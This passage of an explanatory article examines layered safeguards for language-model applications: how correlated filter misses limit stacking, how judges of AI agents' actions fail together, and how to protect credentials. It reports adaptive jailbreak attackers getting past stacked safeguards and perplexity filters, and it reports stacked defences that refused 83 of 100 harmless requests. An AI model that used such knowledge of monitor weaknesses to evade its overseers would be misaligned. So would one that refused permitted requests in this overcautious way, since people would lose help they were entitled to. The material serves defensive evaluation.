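Now suppose that half of each layer's misses come from the same prompts, which defeat all three. Those prompts make up 5 per cent of all attacks. Each layer's other misses also amount to 5 per cent of all attacks, but they fall among the remaining 95 per cent. If those other misses are independent, the share that gets through is

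$$0.05+0.95\left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^3\approx0.0501$$

That is about 5 per cent, or fifty times as much. More generally, if each of $n$ layers misses a share $m$ of attacks, and a share $c$ defeats them all, the stack lets through

$$c+(1-c)\left(\frac{m-c}{1-c}\right)^n$$

Adding layers reduces the second term but does not change $c$. The table also gives the number of attacks, drawn at random from the same mix, that an attacker needs for a 50% chance of success.

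| Layers | Let through, independent | Attacks needed | Let through, half shared | Attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7 | 10% | 7 |
| 2 | 1% | 69 | 5.3% | 13 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 693 | 5.0% | 14 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 6,932 | 5.0% | 14 |

For two layers, one can calculate the overlap from a correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use the identity

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

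where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. If both layers miss 10 per cent, this comes to $0.01+0.09\rho$. A correlation of 0.47 gives the 5.3 per cent in the table. At a correlation of 1, the second layer adds nothing.

### Two language models, or a language model and a rule list

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this overlap for programs that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a credential, before the agent carries them out. The test used 560 actions that a check should block. One layer was a list of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

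| Pair | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pattern list and language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The pattern list made the better second layer, even though it was the less accurate partner. Yang expresses such results as an equivalent number of independent layers, which is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the layers' geometric mean miss rate. The two language models were equivalent to 1.3 independent layers, and the mixed pair to about 2.1. By the same measure, the three half-shared layers in the earlier example are equivalent to only 1.3.

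The mixed pair's result is based on only seven joint misses, and Yang says that the data do not establish independence. The attackers also did not adapt to the checks. Still, all four pairings of the pattern list with a language model did better than all six pairings of language models.

Learned filters can fail together for several reasons. If developers train two classifiers on similar data with few examples in Farsi, both will probably miss a password in a Farsi sentence. Some cases are also hard for any model. Yang attributes between 32 and 62 per cent of the language models' excess joint misses to such cases, depending on how one measures difficulty, but the data are not enough to determine what caused the rest. Using a second model from another company helped little in this test.

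Literal checks fail for other reasons. An exact-match filter misses disguised secrets, but it catches a listed password in any language and with no clue nearby. But different literal checks can still miss the same string. Pattern rules and randomness rules both miss "summer2024", and classifiers often do too, while all three have a good chance of catching a random API key with a fixed format. Stacking detectors therefore helps least with low-entropy strings, where extra protection is most needed, unless one layer has the string on a list.

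### Stacks under attack

An adaptive attacker searches for cases that every layer misses, so the combined layers may do much worse in use than against a random mix of attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B, a 2023 open-weight model that is easy to jailbreak. An automated attacker that knew which safeguards it faced tried to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests. It succeeded 74 per cent of the time against the unprotected model and 3 per cent when the only safeguard was a guard model, a classifier with 8 billion parameters that checked both requests and replies. With all seven safeguards in place, the attacker succeeded 2 per cent of the time, so adding the other six to the guard model made almost no detectable difference.

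The researchers then removed the guard model. The remaining six safeguards together let through 57 per cent of requests, compared with 65 per cent for the best of them alone. Based on separate tests of each safeguard, the expected figure would have been 47 per cent, the share of requests that got past all six in those tests. Chance probably explains part of the gap, because an attack that fails against a safeguard once may succeed on another run. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member.

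The guard model's strength also depended on the attacker. A second attacker, which used a language model to rewrite its prompts, got past the guard 19 per cent of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. A filter for improbable text blocked every prompt with a machine-generated suffix but none of the 100 fluent prompts. These attacks were designed to elicit harmful answers, so the percentages do not apply to passwords.

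*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a more favourable example. In one set of tests, the ReNeLLM attack succeeded against 91 per cent of requests with no defence, 62 per cent with one filter, 47 per cent with two and 38 per cent with three. The same three filters stopped another attack completely, although the first two together let through 18 per cent. But a different filter stopped that attack by itself, so an operator should compare a stack of filters with the best single filter available as well as with its own parts.

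The closest evidence on planted credentials comes from an experiment in which Deep and colleagues removed the output filter from a full stack of defenses. Only fragments of the instructions leaked.

### What each added layer costs

False alarms add up when any one layer can block a reply. If three filters each block 1 per cent of harmless replies, independently, the share that at least one of them blocks is

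$$1-0.99^3\approx0.0297$$

or about 3 per cent. If all three block the same harmless replies, the total stays at 1 per cent. Different failures therefore improve security but can make false alarms worse.

An operator can choose to block a reply only when at least two of the three filters flag it. If the filters err independently, this reduces false alarms from 3 to 0.03 per cent but raises the share of attacks that get through from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent, because two misses are now enough. This rule makes sense for phone numbers, many of which are public, but not for a database password.

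Layers can also interfere with each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their safeguards on 100 harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. The unprotected model refused 8 of them, and the most restrictive safeguard on its own raised this to 39. All seven together refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the seven changed how the model answered, one by adding instructions that encouraged refusal and the other by sending altered copies of the request and taking a vote. Combined with the other five, they produced refusals that could not be predicted by testing each safeguard separately. Ordinary requests would probably be refused less often, since they look less suspicious.

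Hong and colleagues found cases in which adding a defence turned a safe answer into a harmful one. They also found defences that made models less useful on harmless tasks.

Filters that run in parallel delay a reply by as long as the slowest one takes, while the delays of filters that run in sequence add up. A judge that needs the complete reply also prevents streaming. At 50 tokens a second, the user would wait 10 seconds, plus the time the judge takes, before seeing any of a 500-token answer.

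Sending doubtful cases to a person takes staff time, and the layer gives no protection if nobody reads them. One of Yang's language models referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent if reviewers would have stopped all 47, but 9.8 per cent if all 47 went ahead.

Pattern lists need upkeep, and adding rules does not always add protection. Yang's list missed about 6 per cent of dangerous actions on two collections but 53 per cent on a third, which covered cloud services that the rules did not target. Adding a set of cloud rules reduced the list's overall miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, counting referrals as misses. But the new rules stopped nothing that had got past any combination of three language models, because the models already caught the same cases. The provider also answered Yang's requests for one model with a different version in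 50 of 112 batches, so an operator may end up running a stack that nobody has tested.

A list of secrets for an exact-match filter is also a target for thieves. The operator can instead store a cryptographic hash of each secret (a fixed-length code that is easy to compute from the secret but hard to reverse) and compare it with hashes of the strings in each reply. This protects a random 128-bit key well but barely protects a four-digit PIN, because a thief who knows the hashing method can hash all 10,000 possible PINs and look for a match.

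### Measures that change the odds more than another filter

If a credential never enters the model's weights or context, no prompt can make the model disclose it, even if the filters fail. Kenney and colleagues tested a system that works this way.

Access checks in ordinary code do the same for data that the model sometimes needs. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant for a delivery address. If the software fetches only the signed-in customer's record, the assistant cannot disclose anyone else's, however persuasive the request. If it fetches every record and tells the model to choose the right one, the protection depends on the model obeying. OWASP identifies leaving permission checks to the language model as the underlying fault in many cases of system prompt leakage.

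Agents need limits on what they do as well as on what they read. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates access control, which covers the data an agent may use, from action control, which covers its inferences, tools and actions and applies when it acts. For example, an agent may need to read a customer's address to book a delivery but have no permission to email it to a stranger.

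Short-lived keys limit the damage from a leak. A thief who obtains a key at a random point in its life can use it for half that life on average. That is six months for a key that the operator replaces every year and 30 minutes for one that lasts an hour. A program can do a lot of damage in 30 minutes, so the key's permissions still matter.

Changing a secret frequently also defeats slow attacks, though this is easier for some secrets than for others. By Kaneko and Baldwin's formula, an attacker who learns half a bit per reply, with a 10 per cent error rate, needs at least 229 replies to recover a 128-bit key. If the key changes after every 100 requests, the attacker cannot collect enough replies in time. A four-digit PIN could need only 22 replies, so it would have to change far more often, and a birth date cannot change at all.

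Filters also have to cover every route an agent's output can take. If a fifth of an agent's leaks go into an unfiltered log, even perfect filters on the chat window will not stop that fifth. AWS notes that in its own agent memory service, long-term memory removes personal data by default but short-term memory keeps the original text, so operators who are not allowed to store such data have to filter it before it is written there. AWS also recommends recording each detection with its type and destination, and setting an alarm for a sudden rise in detections, which may indicate an attack.

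Other measures, such as deduplication and differentially private training, act before a secret is in the weights, though private training reduces accuracy. For companies that train models on their own data, Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) propose a guarantee that reduces accuracy less, in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*. It hides what a secret is, but not whether the data contain one. For each secret, the company sets a limit on an attacker's chance of reconstructing it. An algorithm then samples the training examples so that the secrets needing most protection appear less often, and training adds noise as usual. In the researchers' tests, this needed about an eighth of the noise of private training on the whole dataset and reduced the model's test loss by about 7.5 per cent.

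One of their proofs shows how much the secret's entropy matters. Suppose that the attacker's best guess is right with probability at most $p$ before seeing the model. If changing the secret's value changes the distribution of trained models by at most $D$ nats of KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions), the attacker's chance afterwards is at most the $q$ that satisfies

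$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}=D$$

With $D=1$, the limit is about 15.5 per cent for a random four-digit PIN and 1.2 per cent for a 128-bit key. Even 1.2 per cent is vastly higher than the chance of guessing the key blindly, because an average limit allows rare complete leaks, as with Anchored Decoding. The company also has to give the algorithm a record of which examples contain which secrets, which Ganesh and colleagues consider perhaps the hardest part of using their method.

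### After a secret is in the weights

Most of these measures come too late to protect a string that the model has already memorised. Access checks do not help, because the model can repeat it without querying a database. If the string is a key, replacing the key makes the memorised copy useless.

| Measure | Secret in the context | Secret already in the weights | Weights already published |
|---|---|---|---|
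| Keep it out of the prompt | Yes | No | No |
| Check access in code | Yes | No | No |
| Replace the secret | Yes, if it can change | Yes, if it can change | Yes, if it can change |
| Filter every output route | Partly | Partly | No |
| Deduplicate or train privately | No | Only by retraining | Only for new releases |

Publishing the weights removes every layer outside the model, including the filters and rate limits. If trained refusals and two outside filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks independently, the hosted product lets through 0.1 per cent, but the downloaded model lets through 10 per cent. Further training can also weaken the refusals. The developer can publish a corrected version, but cannot recall the copies people already have.

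Protection that acts on the training data stays with the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained on data that developers had filtered to remove dangerous material. Adding circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers, made the models more resistant to attacks that supplied examples in the prompt and to attacks on their internal activity. Layers inside a model can therefore complement each other. Protecting private data this way would require finding the sensitive strings before training, and detectors miss some of them.

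### What professional guidance asks for

In August 2026 OWASP (2026) updated its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The new edition is based partly on thousands of real incidents and refers to other frameworks, including those of NIST, the US standards agency. A summary by the security company Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, lists the changes. Sensitive information disclosure stayed second, behind prompt injection, and excessive agency (giving an agent too much power) rose from sixth to third. "System Prompt Leakage" became "Hidden Context Exposure", which covers anything the application places in the context out of the user's sight. This includes secrets in stored notes and retrieved documents, which an operator who checks only the system prompt can easily overlook.

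In the 2025 edition of its list, OWASP wrote that restrictions in the system prompt could reduce disclosure, but that models may not always follow them and attackers can get round them, according to the Japanese translation, *LLM02:2025 機密情報の開示 (Sensitive Information Disclosure)*. In the entry on system prompts, OWASP wrote that the prompt should not "be used as a security control". Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in OWASP's announcement of the 2026 edition that security must start by "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled", and called for enforceable limits on what these systems can access, decide and do.

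Google's guidance for app developers, *Prevent sensitive information disclosure* (Android Developers), also recommends layers of protection, but gives priority to cleaning data before it reaches the model. It recommends regular red-teaming too.

AWS is more confident about filters, claiming in its guidance that scanning every output path "keeps sensitive content inside the agent's authorized handling scope". Later on the same page, it says only that the filter "helps keep" the content there, a weaker claim that fits the evidence better.
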